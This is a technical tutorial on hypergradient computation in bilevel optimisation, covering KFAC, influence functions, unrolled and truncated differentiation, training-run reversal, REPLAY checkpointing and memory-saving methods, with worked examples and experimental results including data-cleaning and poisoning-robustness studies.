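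The inverse of B ⊗ A is B⁻¹ ⊗ A⁻¹. Applying it to a vector gives B⁻¹XA⁻¹, where X is the vector reshaped to match the layer's weight matrix. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact block has 10¹² entries. KFAC instead stores and inverts two matrices with a million entries each. It usually damps A and B separately, which keeps the inversion fast.

KFAC suits deep networks when q must be recomputed at every outer update. Its accuracy is harder to assess than conjugate gradient's, because extra computation cannot remove the error from KFAC's approximations.

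Liao and colleagues replaced the solvers in existing bilevel methods with KFAC. They first measured the error in approximating the damped inverse Hessian for linear regression with 100 data points. As the number of parameters grew from 10 to 500, KFAC's relative error stayed at 0.8%, while the error of ten conjugate-gradient iterations rose from 0.06% to 7.8% and that of fifty Neumann terms from 0.01% to 14%. KFAC was the least accurate of the three on the smallest problem. The test favours KFAC because its approximation is exact for linear regression, so the results show that it tolerates poor conditioning but don't measure its accuracy in deep networks.

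#### Cleaning noisy labels

Their main experiments used data hypercleaning, in which the outer variables are weights on training examples with unreliable labels and V is the loss on clean data. They trained ResNet-18 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, half of which had random labels. Using KFAC in three existing methods made all three converge faster and reach a lower test loss. The advantage was smaller for a three-layer network and a linear model.

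Much of KFAC's running time goes to updating the matrices A and B. Updating them at every outer update took 0.69 seconds per outer update and gave a best test loss of 1.24. Updating them only at every tenth outer update reduced the time to 0.26 seconds but raised the best loss to 1.35. EKFAC, a refinement that corrects the eigenvalues, achieved lower losses than KFAC at every interval but was slower, taking 1.83 seconds when the matrices were updated every time.

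Liao and colleagues then cleaned three text-classification datasets while fine-tuning a 110-million-parameter BERT. They trained only the last layer, the last seven layers or all twelve. The comparison included conjugate gradient with three iterations, Neumann series with three and ten terms, and SAMA, which replaces H with the identity. The table gives the results, averaged over five runs, for TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by type.

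| Solver | Last layer: accuracy | Last layer: time | All 12 layers: accuracy | All 12 layers: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60.1% | 73 s | 60.6% | 190 s |
| SAMA | 62.9% | 603 s | 59.8% | 1,039 s |
| Conjugate gradient | 75.6% | 964 s | 62.8% | 4,610 s |
| Neumann, 3 terms | 53.5% | 1,209 s | 61.4% | 3,823 s |
| Neumann, 10 terms | 70.7% | 1,682 s | 61.5% | 8,729 s |
| KFAC | 77.6% | 773 s | 63.7% | 1,988 s |

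With all twelve layers, KFAC took less than half as long as conjugate gradient and less than a quarter as long as the ten-term Neumann series, and it used less memory than either. SAMA was still the fastest, taking about half as long as KFAC, and used slightly less memory.

The accuracy results are less clear-cut. On the full model, KFAC beat conjugate gradient by 0.9 percentage points on TREC, 0.4 on SemEval and 2.5 on YouTube, but results typically varied by one to two points between runs. Conjugate gradient also ran for only three iterations, so KFAC was compared with a rough solution of the system. The evidence that curvature helps is stronger, because KFAC beat SAMA on all three datasets at every depth, by 2 to 15 points.

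On TREC, KFAC's accuracy was 14 points higher when only the last layer was trainable than when more layers were. Liao and colleagues suggest that the smaller problem makes the hypergradient more stable.

They found smaller gains on CIFAR images when some classes were much rarer than others. Weighting the examples with KFAC gave the best accuracy in eight of ten settings, 0.2 to 1.1 points above SAMA.

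#### Measuring robustness to poisoning

Liao and colleagues also tested KFAC on indiscriminate poisoning, with poisoned examples amounting to 3% of the data. They replaced the Hessian-based solver in TGDA, an existing attack, with KFAC and measured how much accuracy models lost when retrained on the poisoned data.

| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | Loss of accuracy, original solver | Loss of accuracy, KFAC | Time, original solver | Time, KFAC |
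|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.3% | 2.8 points | 5.4 points | 0.7 h | 0.4 h |
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 98.0% | 1.5 points | 4.0 points | 7.3 h | 3.2 h |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 64.3% | 2.0 points | 3.4 points | 21.5 h | 6.2 h |

The same learners looked considerably less robust with a better solver, so some of the apparent robustness in the original results was due to a weak search. This is a reason to report the solver and its settings alongside any robustness figure. However, all three models are small, and the damage was modest even with KFAC.

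A second test, on unlearnable examples, shows that a better hypergradient does not always give the strongest attack. Unlearnable examples are training images with small alterations that prevent a model from learning much from them. A ResNet-18 trained on the original images reached 92.4% accuracy. Alterations found with conjugate gradient lowered this to 78.2% and took 11.5 hours to compute, while those found with KFAC lowered it to 42.3% and took 3.8 hours. A simpler method that does not solve a bilevel problem lowered it to 32.7% in under half an hour.

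### Influence functions

Tuning and poisoning apply the implicit formula repeatedly, retraining at least partly after each update of z. An influence function applies it once, to estimate the effect of changing one training example's weight or content. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted the technique from robust statistics to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

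If the outer variable is an extra weight on one training example and V is the loss on a test example, the row of M for this variable is g, the gradient of the training example's loss, and the hypergradient is −g·q. If L is an average over n examples, removing one changes its weight by −1/n, so V should change by about g·q/n. Since q depends only on the test example, solving Hq = ∇V once is enough to estimate the effect of removing any of the n training examples. If the outer variable is instead the content of a training example, the result is the hypergradient for a poisoning point.

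Koh and Liang checked these estimates on a logistic regression model trained on 55,000 MNIST digits. For the 500 training examples with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit, the estimates closely matched the changes they measured by removing each example and retraining. They also estimated q with a Neumann series that used one random training example per term. Ten repetitions of 5,000 terms were accurate enough, and used 50,000 single-example products in total, compared with 55,000 for one full Hessian-vector product.

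The estimate extrapolates a slope, so it works best when the change is small. In the one-weight model, g is w − a = −1, and the estimated change in V from removing the only datum is g·q = −0.667. This would make V negative, which is impossible. The weight actually falls to 0 and V stays at 0.5. Removing one of 55,000 examples is usually a far smaller change.

The theory also assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that training is complete. For models that met neither condition, Koh and Liang used a convex quadratic approximation of the loss around the trained parameters and still found the estimates informative. Later work has found that the estimates can fail in deep networks (see the section on checking the gradient).

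### Conditions for using the formula

**Training must have converged.** Stopping early affects ∇V, H and M. If training in the one-weight model stops at w = 2.2 instead of 2, then ∇V is 1.2, q is 0.8 and the hypergradient for λ is −1.76. A 10% error in the weight therefore produces a 32% error in the hypergradient.

When L is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some positive number μ everywhere, the distance from the minimum is at most the length of ∇L divided by μ. Pedregosa uses this bound to decide when to stop training. At w = 2.2 the gradient is 0.3, so the bound is 0.3/1.5 = 0.2, which is the exact distance in this example.

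Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Curvature-Aware Hypergradient Approximation for Bilevel Optimization*, reduce this error with Newton's method. Along with Hq = ∇V, they approximately solve Hv = ∇L and subtract v from the parameters. An exact Newton step makes the bound on the hypergradient error proportional to the square of the distance from the minimum instead of the distance itself. In the example, v is 0.2, and a single step brings the weight to exactly 2. For general losses, this advantage depends on starting close to the minimum.

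**The Hessian must be invertible.** Large networks usually violate this condition, because many combinations of parameters fit the training data equally well. The optimum w\*(z) is then not unique, and the computed derivative depends partly on the damping or on where the solver stops. A regularisation term ½λ‖w‖² makes the Hessian invertible if the rest of the loss is convex, but may not do so in a deep network.

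**The outer variables must be continuous and must appear in the training loss.** Regularisation strengths, example weights and the pixels of a poisoning point qualify. Learning rates do not, because they affect the path of training but not the condition ∇L = 0. Their mixed derivatives are zero, so the formula returns a hypergradient of zero even if a different learning rate would have led to a better minimum. The same is true of the starting parameters, unless the loss contains a term that depends on them.

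## Differentiating through every training step

Unrolled differentiation treats the whole training run as one long computation and applies the chain rule to every step. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) describes this as differentiating the path the algorithm takes rather than the conditions at the solution. The method gives the exact hypergradient of that run, even if training stopped before converging, but it usually needs the parameters from every step.

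### The backward recursion

Suppose training consists of T steps of gradient descent with step size η:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ, z).

A change in z affects wₜ₊₁ in two ways. It alters the gradient at this step directly, and it has already altered wₜ through the earlier steps. Differentiating the update gives both effects:

dwₜ₊₁/dz = (I − ηHₜ) dwₜ/dz − ηMₜᵀ,

where Hₜ and Mₜ are the Hessian and the mixed second-derivative matrix at wₜ.

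The hypergradient requires only the product of the final derivative with ∇V, so one can work backwards from the end using vectors alone. Let pₜ be the gradient of the final V with respect to wₜ, meaning the effect of nudging the parameters at step t and then continuing training as before. At the end of training, p is simply ∇V. Each earlier value follows from the one after it:

pₜ = pₜ₊₁ − ηHₜpₜ₊₁.

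The step from wₜ to wₜ₊₁ adds −ηMₜpₜ₊₁ to the hypergradient. Each step therefore takes one Hessian-vector product and one product with the mixed matrix:

1. Train for T steps, storing the parameters before each one.
2. Set p to ∇V at the final parameters, and set g to ∂V/∂z.
3. For t = T − 1 down to 0, compute Mₜp and Hₜp at the stored wₜ. Subtract η times Mₜp from g, then subtract η times Hₜp from p.
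4. Return g, which is the hypergradient. The final p is the gradient of V with respect to the starting parameters.

If training used random batches or dropout, Hₜ and Mₜ must be computed with the same batch and dropout mask as step t of the original run.

Maclaurin and colleagues give a version for gradient descent with momentum, in which each step follows a running average of recent gradients. It also needs two such products per step, so its running time, like that of training, grows in proportion to T. Other optimisers keep additional quantities from step to step, so the stored state includes these as well as the parameters. Engstrom and colleagues cover all such optimisers by applying automatic differentiation to the dot product of p with the result of a single update, which gives the required products without a hand-derived formula.

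Two published pseudocode listings each contain a misprint. In *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017), the backward loop ends one step too soon and omits the contribution of the first training step, although the paper's equation for the sum is correct. In Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' printed algorithm, the line that updates the hypergradient for the poisoning points uses the product meant for the hyperparameters.

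In the one-weight model (a = 3, λ = 0.5, b = 1), training from w = 0 with a step size of 0.5 gives weights of 1.5, 1.875 and 1.969, approaching the trained value of 2. After three steps, ∇V is 0.969, and the backward pass for λ is as follows.

| Training step | Weight before the step | p after the step | Contribution, −0.5 × weight × p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 1.875 | 0.969 | −0.908 |
| Second | 1.5 | 0.242 | −0.182 |
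| First | 0 | 0.061 | 0 |

The hypergradient is the sum, −1.090. Repeating the three steps with λ = 0.51 lowers V from 0.4692 to 0.4584, and the resulting slope of about −1.08 agrees with the hypergradient. The implicit value of −1.333 is also correct, but it applies to a fully trained model.

The first step contributes nothing here because the penalty's slope is zero at w = 0, so this test would not detect the misprint in the loop. Differentiating with respect to the training datum a would reveal it, because the correct answer is 0.636 and omitting the first step gives 0.605.

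### Forward accumulation

One can also apply the recursion for dw/dz during training. The derivative starts at zero, is updated at every step, and gives the hypergradient when multiplied by ∇V. In the example, the derivative of the weight with respect to λ is 0 after one step, −0.75 after two and −1.125 after three, approaching −1.333 as training continues. Multiplying −1.125 by the ∇V value of 0.969 gives the same hypergradient as before, −1.090.

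Forward accumulation can discard old parameters, so its memory use does not grow with the length of training. However, dw/dz has one column per outer variable, and each column needs its own Hessian-vector product at every step. Franceschi and colleagues measured both methods on a network with 199,210 weights trained for 1,000 steps. Forward accumulation's running time rose linearly with the number of hyperparameters, while reverse accumulation's stayed essentially constant.

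Forward accumulation needs too much memory for poisoning. In the CIFAR-10 attack by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, dw/dz would have as many entries as the mixed matrix and take up 855 GB. Reverse accumulation stores 0.8 MB of parameters per training step, or 0.8 GB for a thousand steps.

When there are only a few hyperparameters, the forward method is useful because it can provide a hypergradient at any point in training. Franceschi and colleagues used it to tune a speech-recognition network with more than 15 million parameters as it trained, updating the learning rate, the momentum and the weight on a secondary task every 200 batches. The network classified 62.0% of speech frames correctly after 164 minutes, compared with 60.4% for a 300-minute random search and 59.8% for a network trained with standard settings on the main task alone. Part of the advantage came from a good starting value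 for the secondary weight, found by an earlier grid search. With all three hyperparameters starting at zero, the method reached 61.4% in 289 minutes.

Updating the hyperparameters during training was essential for a model of this size. With a fixed number of epochs before each update, the search made no appreciable progress in 24 hours. But hypergradients computed during training are only approximate, because dw/dz still contains contributions from earlier hyperparameter values.

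A separate learning rate for every step would require T outer variables, which would remove the method's advantage. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons* (2020) keeps the number small by sharing each learning rate across several steps.

### Choosing a method

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compare how the main methods scale. In the table, d is the number of parameters, m the number of outer variables, T the number of training steps and κ the condition number of H. The entries omit constant factors, and the time for exact inversion excludes training.

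| Method | Time | Memory | Needs converged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inversion | d³ | d² | yes |
| Conjugate gradient | (T + √κ)d | m + d | yes |
| Reverse accumulation | Td | m + Td | no |
| Forward accumulation | mTd | md | no |

Exact inversion is practical only for small models, where it is useful for checking the other methods. Conjugate gradient suits problems with many outer variables if training converges reliably and H has no negative eigenvalues. It needs little memory, but T must be large enough to reach the minimum.

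Reverse accumulation suits problems with many outer variables where training stops early, as in most poisoning attacks on neural networks. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues chose it because the attacker would otherwise have to train to convergence after every change to the poisoning points. Because training stops early, the hypergradient describes a partly trained model, so a robustness test should still measure the damage on a fully trained one. Forward accumulation is best for a few hyperparameters and a long training run.

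The Td term is the main obstacle to using reverse accumulation on large models. The next section explains how to avoid storing every step.

### Learning rates and starting points

Unlike the implicit formula, unrolled differentiation can handle learning rates and starting parameters, because both appear in the training steps.

If each step has its own learning rate, the derivative of V with respect to the rate at step t is −∇L(wₜ)·pₜ₊₁. In the one-weight example, the training gradients at the three steps are −3, −0.75 and −0.1875. Multiplying each gradient by the matching pₜ₊₁ from the table and changing the sign gives 0.182 at each step. If all three steps share a single rate, the derivative is the sum of these three values, 0.545.

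The sign is positive because a higher learning rate moves the weight closer to 2, and so further from the validation datum at 1. A tuner would therefore lower the learning rate, which has the same effect as stopping early. This result is specific to a three-step run. In a run long enough to converge, the learning rate would hardly affect V in this model.

The derivative with respect to the starting weight is the final value of p in the backward pass, about 0.015. It shrinks by a factor of four with each extra training step, because this model has a single minimum and the starting weight soon has little effect on the result. A deep network has many minima, so its starting point can matter even after long training. Meta-learning mostly avoids the shrinking derivative by using short training runs.

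### Equivalence with the Neumann series

Suppose training has already converged and one unrolls K further steps from the trained parameters. The training gradient is zero there, so the parameters stay where they are, and every step has the same H and M. Starting the recursion from dw/dz = 0 gives

dw/dz = −η[I + (I − ηH) + … + (I − ηH)ᴷ⁻¹]Mᵀ

after K steps. The factor in front of Mᵀ, apart from its minus sign, is exactly the K-term Neumann approximation to H⁻¹, with the training step size η as its step α.

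This holds in the one-weight model. If training starts at w = 2, the derivative is −0.5 × 2 = −1 after one step, 0.25 × (−1) − 1 = −1.25 after two and −1.3125 after three. Since ∇V is 1, these are also the hypergradients, and they equal the values from one, two and three Neumann terms in the previous section.

Lorraine and colleagues derived this equivalence with a step size of 1. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) presents it for a general step size, without assuming that L is quadratic. In Lorraine and colleagues' image-augmentation experiment, three unrolled steps gave a test accuracy of 94.7%, almost the same as with three Neumann terms. Since the Neumann series needs less memory, there is little reason to unroll from a converged model.

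### Truncation and its bias

Truncated unrolling runs the backward pass through only the last K training steps. This saves time and requires storing only K sets of parameters. In the three-step example, K = 1 gives a hypergradient of −0.908 instead of −1.090.

Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, proved a bound on this error. If the curvature of L is at least μ everywhere and η is at most 1 divided by its largest value, the error is at most

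(1 − ημ)ᴷ/(ημ) × ‖∇V‖ × B,

where B is the largest size of ηMₜ among the omitted steps. For K = 1 in the example, the bound is 0.242 and the actual error is 0.182.

The bound falls exponentially with K, but slowly if L is nearly flat in some direction, for the same reason that the Neumann series converges slowly there. The bound is also much weaker if L is bowl-shaped only near the end of training, because downward curvature in the earlier steps can amplify the omitted contributions. In that case, the bound doubles with each additional step left out.

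A biased hypergradient can still point in a useful direction. Shaban and colleagues proved that even K = 1 can lead to a point where the true hypergradient is zero, given long enough training and a small enough step size. The proof requires that any direct effect of z on V not conflict with its effect through training. It also requires at least as many outer variables as parameters, and hyperparameter tuning rarely has that many. The two-parameter example in the previous section has only one outer variable, and truncating to one step gives its hypergradient the wrong sign.

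One test of truncation used data hypercleaning, with 5,000 MNIST training examples, half of them mislabelled. A linear classifier trained for 100 steps between updates to the weights on the training examples.

| Steps differentiated | Validation loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.413 | 87.50% |
| 5 | 0.383 | 88.05% |
| 25 | 0.382 | 88.12% |
| 100 (all) | 0.380 | 88.33% |

Truncating to five steps achieved most of the benefit in about half the time. But the true hypergradient did not fall to zero, so the search settled at slightly wrong weights.

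In a second test, they tuned a network to recognise handwritten characters from one example each, with 50 training steps per task. After 5,000 outer updates, accuracy was 95.6% with one step differentiated, 96.3% with ten and 95.8% with all 50. Each update took 0.4 seconds with one step differentiated and 2.2 seconds with all 50. The one-step version could therefore run 15,000 updates in less time than the full version took for 5,000, and its accuracy rose to 97.7%. The error in the hypergradient fell exponentially with K, the number of steps differentiated, only when the training loss included a regularisation term, as the theory suggests.

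### When longer unrolling is worse

Unrolling more steps can also make the estimate less accurate if the aim is the hypergradient of a fully trained model. For example, if the one-weight model starts at w = 10, the first three steps take the weight to 4, 2.5 and 2.125, approaching 2. Its derivative with respect to λ starts at 0 and is −5, −3.25 and −2.063 after those steps, approaching −1.333. Differentiating only the third step gives −1.25, which is much closer to that limit than −2.063.

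*Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) analyses this effect, which takes its name from *The Curse of Unrolling* (2022). Early steps take place far from the minimum, where H and M may differ greatly from their final values, and the resulting errors persist in the recursion. The paper's bound on the error contains a term that grows at first and then shrinks. This term is larger when training starts far from the minimum or converges slowly.

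One recommendation is to leave the early steps out of the differentiation and spend the saved computation on training. Differentiating a step in reverse takes three to four times as much computation as the step itself. With a factor of three, the computation needed to train for 500 steps and differentiate all of them is enough to train for 800 steps and differentiate the last 400. Starting each run from the previous run's parameters has a similar benefit, because it skips most of the early phase of training.

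This advice applies when a short run is used in place of full training. If the real run will have three steps, the correct derivative is −2.063, not −1.25. Truncation is also unsuitable for tuning starting parameters or early learning rates, because it sets their hypergradients to zero.

Another way to save computation is to shorten the training run and differentiate through all of it. *NoiseRater* (2026) does this to train a network that selects useful noise samples for training an image generator. The table shows the generator's FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones (lower is better), and the computation needed to train the network.

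| Steps in each run | Training time (GPU-hours) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 60.01 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 60.19 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 59.97 |
| 7 | 21.5 | 61.41 |
| No noise selection | – | 61.69 |

One step worked about as well as five, and seven worked poorly. The paper attributes the poor result to the instability of long unrolled gradients, but it did not retune the outer learning rate for seven steps, so a smaller rate might have helped.

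Some researchers accept random noise in the hypergradient to avoid the bias of truncation. *Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) argues that the bias is significant in large models when memory permits only a small K. It uses forward accumulation along random directions in the space of outer variables. Each direction needs one column instead of m, and multiplying the resulting slope by the direction gives an estimate that is correct on average. The noise grows with the number of outer variables, so a problem with many may need many directions per update.

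## Time and memory in deep networks

The backward pass of reverse accumulation needs the products Hₜp and Mₜp at every training step. Differentiating p·∇L once gives both and takes two to three times as long as computing a gradient. Including the training run itself, one hypergradient therefore takes about as much computation as three or four training runs, provided the machine can store the state from every step.

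Storage is usually the bigger obstacle. The smaller of the two networks that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked has 25,393 parameters, which take up 0.1 MB as 32-bit numbers, so storing them for each of 700 training steps requires about 71 MB. A model with a billion parameters needs 4 GB per step, or 40 TB for 10,000 steps. Adam, a common optimiser for large networks, also keeps two running averages for each parameter, and storing those as well raises the total to 120 TB.

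Activations, the intermediate values the network computes for each batch of data, take up even more space. Software that applies reverse mode to the whole run as one program must keep the activations from every step. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this would take terabytes even for a toy model trained on MNIST. The step-by-step recursion in the previous section stores only the training state (the weights and the optimiser's running averages) and recomputes each step's activations when the backward pass reaches that step.

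### Reversing the training run

Maclaurin and colleagues avoided storing the states by running training backwards. Their method applies to gradient descent with momentum, in which the optimiser keeps a velocity v alongside the weights. Each step updates the velocity and then moves the weights:

v ← γv − (1 − γ)∇L(w), then w ← w + αv,

where γ is the momentum, between 0 and 1, and α is the learning rate. To undo a step, one first subtracts αv from the weights, which gives the earlier weights. One then computes the gradient there and recovers the earlier velocity as (v + (1 − γ)∇L(w))/γ.

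For example, take the one-weight model with γ = 0.5 and α = 1. Two steps from w = 0 and v = 0 give velocities of 1.5 and 1.125, and weights of 1.5 and 2.625. Undoing the second step gives w = 2.625 − 1.125 = 1.5. The gradient there is −0.75, so v = (1.125 − 0.375)/0.5 = 1.5, as it should be. (The paper's forward listing moves the weights by the old velocity, which would break this procedure. Its reverse listing assumes the new one.)

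In practice, rounding errors ruin the calculation. Each reversed step divides the velocity by γ, which magnifies any error in it. With γ = 0.9, a hundred reversed steps multiply an error by about 38,000. Maclaurin and colleagues attribute the problem to optimisation itself, which discards information because it leads many starting points to the same minimum. Retracing the path therefore requires storing the information that each step discards.

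They do this with integer arithmetic. Weights and velocities are 64-bit integers, and γ is a fraction such as 9/10. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder, which goes into a separate integer called the information buffer. Multiplying by 9 then leaves room to add a number from 0 to 8 without losing anything, so the method moves some of the buffer's contents back into the velocity. With a velocity of 1,237 and a buffer of 5, the calculation is:

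1. Divide 1,237 by 10 to get 123, remainder 7. The buffer becomes 5 × 10 + 7 = 57.
2. Multiply 123 by 9 to get 1,107.
3. Divide the buffer by 9 to get 6, remainder 3. The velocity becomes 1,107 + 3 = 1,110, and the buffer becomes 6.

Running these operations in reverse returns exactly 1,237 and 5. The new velocity differs slightly from 0.9 × 1,237 = 1,113.3, but the difference is negligible for the much larger integers that represent real velocities.

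On average, the buffer grows by 0.15 bits per parameter per step when γ is 0.9, and by 0.029 bits when γ is 0.98. Storing a new 32-bit number at each step would take about 200 and 1,000 times as much memory, respectively. The billion-parameter model therefore needs 190 GB or 36 GB instead of 40 TB.

Even so, Engstrom and colleagues chose not to use reversal. It does not work with common algorithms such as gradient descent without momentum, and it requires a fixed-precision number format that large-scale training software does not support.

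### Approximate reversal in a poisoning attack

Muñoz-González and colleagues applied reversal to plain gradient descent with a fixed step size. Recovering wₜ from wₜ₊₁ requires adding back η∇L(wₜ), which depends on the unknown wₜ. Their algorithm uses the gradient at wₜ₊₁ instead, so its reversal is only approximate, although they describe this form of gradient descent as exactly traceable.

The three-step run from the previous section, which ended at a weight of 1.969, shows the effect.

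| Step undone | True earlier weight | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 1.875 | 1.945 |
| Second | 1.5 | 1.904 |
| First | 0 | 1.833 |

Each reversed step adds an error of about η²H∇L, so a smaller step size helps, but the errors accumulate.

The algorithm also evaluates the second derivatives at the later weight. For the regularisation strength λ, it gives a hypergradient of −1.247 instead of −1.090. This is close to the −1.252 that a three-term Neumann series gives at the final weight, because the recovered weights stay near the final weight. For the training datum a, the algorithm gives the correct hypergradient of 0.636, because neither of the second derivatives involved depends on the weight.

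When training has nearly converged, the approximate reversal behaves much like implicit differentiation, and its result may still be a good direction for an attack. However, that result is not the exact hypergradient of a shortened training run, and the runs in these experiments had only 60 to 200 steps. Storing the weights at every step would have been easy at this scale, taking less than 2 MB for all 60 steps of the paper's ten-class logistic regression on MNIST.

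### Checkpointing and REPLAY

Checkpointing stores the training state at only some steps and recovers the others by rerunning training from the nearest earlier checkpoint. Storing every second state halves the memory and adds half a training run. In 2015, Maclaurin and colleagues thought checkpointing would need too much memory for large networks trained for thousands of steps. Applying checkpointing recursively removes most of this difficulty. Kemaev and colleagues cite 1992 work by Griewank in which storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

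REPLAY, the algorithm of Engstrom and colleagues, uses recursive checkpointing to compute exact hypergradients. The user chooses a number k, which sets how many segments each stretch of training is split into. With k = 10 and 10,000 steps, it works as follows:

1. Train the model, saving the state at the start of each 1,000-step segment.
2. Rerun the last of these segments, saving the state every 100 steps.
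3. Rerun the last 100 steps, saving the state every 10 steps.
4. Rerun the last 10 steps, saving every state, and take the backward pass through them.
5. Delete those states and move to the preceding 10 steps, rerunning longer segments whenever their checkpoints run out.

There are four levels with at most ten states each, so REPLAY stores about 40 states at a time instead of 10,000. In general, it stores about k logₖT states and needs 1 + logₖT training runs, which is five in this case. (Four are enough if the original training run saves the first set of checkpoints.)

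The table compares the options for a model with a billion parameters trained for 10,000 steps. The memory figures include only stored weights or, for reversal, the information buffer. The last column excludes the backward pass, which adds the equivalent of two to three training runs.

| Method | Storage | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Store every step | 40 TB | 1 |
| Reversal, momentum 0.9 | 190 GB | 1 |
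| Reversal, momentum 0.98 | 36 GB | 1 |
| REPLAY, k = 100 | 800 GB | 3 |
| REPLAY, k = 10 | 160 GB | 5 |
| REPLAY, k = 2 | 106 GB | 14 |

A k of about 10 is a reasonable compromise here, since lowering it to 2 saves only a third of the storage but nearly triples the number of runs. With Adam, each state is three times as large, so k = 10 would require 480 GB, which is too much for a single GPU but fits on an ordinary disk. Including the backward pass, each hypergradient takes as much computation as seven or eight training runs. A search with 50 outer updates would therefore take the computation of 350 to 400 runs, and the updates must run sequentially.

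REPLAY fixes the data order, the random changes to training examples and all other randomness so that reruns reproduce the original training exactly.

Engstrom and colleagues used REPLAY on models with up to two billion parameters, but their largest experiments were less demanding than they appear in the table. They fine-tuned the two-billion-parameter language model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each stored state therefore needs to include only the added weights and their optimiser averages.

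They also trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, for 3,125 steps. The outer variables were weights on the training examples, which entered the loss only at step 2,800. Earlier steps contribute nothing to the hypergradient, so the backward pass only needs to cover the last tenth of training. The batches of 4,096 examples were still too large for the hardware, so the researchers processed each one in smaller pieces and recomputed activations within the step.

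REPLAY is still used. *Guided Iterative Data Collection for Imitation Learning*, which introduces *GUILD* (2026), uses it to calculate how each recorded demonstration affects the trained policy.

### Activations within a single step

Checkpointing the training run limits the number of stored states, but the activations of one step must still fit in memory while the software differentiates that step. Kemaev and colleagues call the memory for these activations dynamic, because each step reuses it. Static memory holds the inputs and the stored states throughout the calculation. In the standard implementation, dynamic memory was 50 to 100 times as large as static memory for their smallest language models and 5 to 10 times as large for their largest. These runs had only two training steps per outer update, so static memory would make up a larger share of the total in a longer run.

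The MixFlow-MG method reduces dynamic memory by computing Hessian-vector products with forward-over-reverse differentiation. The models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Block rematerialisation, a standard way to save memory, keeps only the input of each block and recomputes the values inside the block when needed.

Reverse-over-reverse must store values for every block because its outer sweep goes back through the inner backward pass. Forward-over-reverse computes the rates of change alongside the inner pass and can reuse one buffer for each block in turn. Kemaev and colleagues estimate that dynamic memory then no longer grows with the number of blocks. Consistent with this estimate, they measured memory savings that rise in proportion to the number of layers.

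The third change is to save the gradient from each training step instead of recomputing it. The table shows how the three changes combine for a model with 489 million parameters. The GPUs in these tests had 80 GB of memory, and the TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips) had 96 GB.

| Block rematerialisation | Forward-over-reverse | Saved gradients | GPU memory | TPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
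| no | no | no | 371 GB | 274 GB |
| yes | no | no | 180 GB | 124 GB |
| no | yes | no | 286 GB | 168 GB |
| yes | no | yes | 182 GB | 131 GB |
| yes | yes | no | 175 GB | 44 GB |
| yes | yes | yes | 55 GB | 47 GB |

On the GPU, only the full combination fits in memory. Forward-over-reverse hardly helps on the GPU unless the software also saves the gradients, but on the TPU it provides most of the benefit even without saved gradients. Saving them still reduces the TPU's time per outer update from 5.13 to 4.12 seconds. The difference between the two devices comes from their compilers, so these results may not hold for other software versions.

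Results for a model with 44 million parameters show that saving memory can increase running time. On the GPU, the full combination took 1.19 seconds and used 16 GB, compared with 1.33 seconds and 54 GB for block rematerialisation alone. But forward-over-reverse without saved gradients took 1.51 seconds. On the TPU, the full combination took 0.94 seconds and used 13 GB, while saving gradients without the other two changes took 0.70 seconds and used 46 GB. Block rematerialisation may therefore be a poor choice if a model already fits in memory.

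Kemaev and colleagues also compared models with 44 million to 16 billion parameters. For the largest, MixFlow-MG reduced dynamic memory by a factor of about 10 on GPUs and 23 to 25 on TPUs. The standard version needed more than ten times the available memory from about a billion parameters upwards, so these ratios compare memory requirements, not completed runs.

Total memory fell by a smaller factor, four to six, because MixFlow-MG does not change static memory. To reduce static memory, Kemaev and colleagues suggest splitting the stored states across several devices, reversing the optimiser's steps as Maclaurin and colleagues did, or using logarithmic checkpointing. All three are compatible with MixFlow-MG. A long training run of a large transformer would probably need something like REPLAY for the stored states and MixFlow-MG for the activations.

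### Precision and attention code

Second derivatives take extra operations, and Engstrom and colleagues' implementation of REPLAY also needs 32-bit numbers or TensorFloat-32, a GPU format that speeds up multiplication by keeping fewer digits. Large models usually train with 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 32-bit numbers and are faster for GPUs to process. A developer who differentiates through training may therefore have to give up these memory and speed savings.

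Another limitation in 2025 was the lack of fast code for second derivatives of attention, the operation by which a transformer relates each token of a text to the others. For a sequence of N tokens, attention involves an N-by-N matrix of scores. FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation, avoids storing this matrix in the GPU's main memory by processing small tiles in faster on-chip memory and recomputing scores when needed.

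FlashAttention provides hand-written code for the forward pass and the first backward pass, but not for differentiating the backward pass. Developers had to use ordinary attention code for that step, which stores several N-by-N matrices. In early 2025, Engstrom and colleagues wrote that no specialised software existed for differentiating the backward pass.

*GradMem* (2026), which trains language models to store a text in memory by gradient descent, includes hand-written second derivatives for attention. At 1,024 tokens, these reduced the time of the backward pass from about 1,000 to 600 milliseconds and peak memory from about 60 to 30 GB.

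*FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) extends FlashAttention's tiling to the second backward pass. Some outputs are sums over the rows of the score matrix and others are sums over its columns, so the algorithm goes through the tiles twice, storing only two numbers per token in between. The result is exact apart from rounding.

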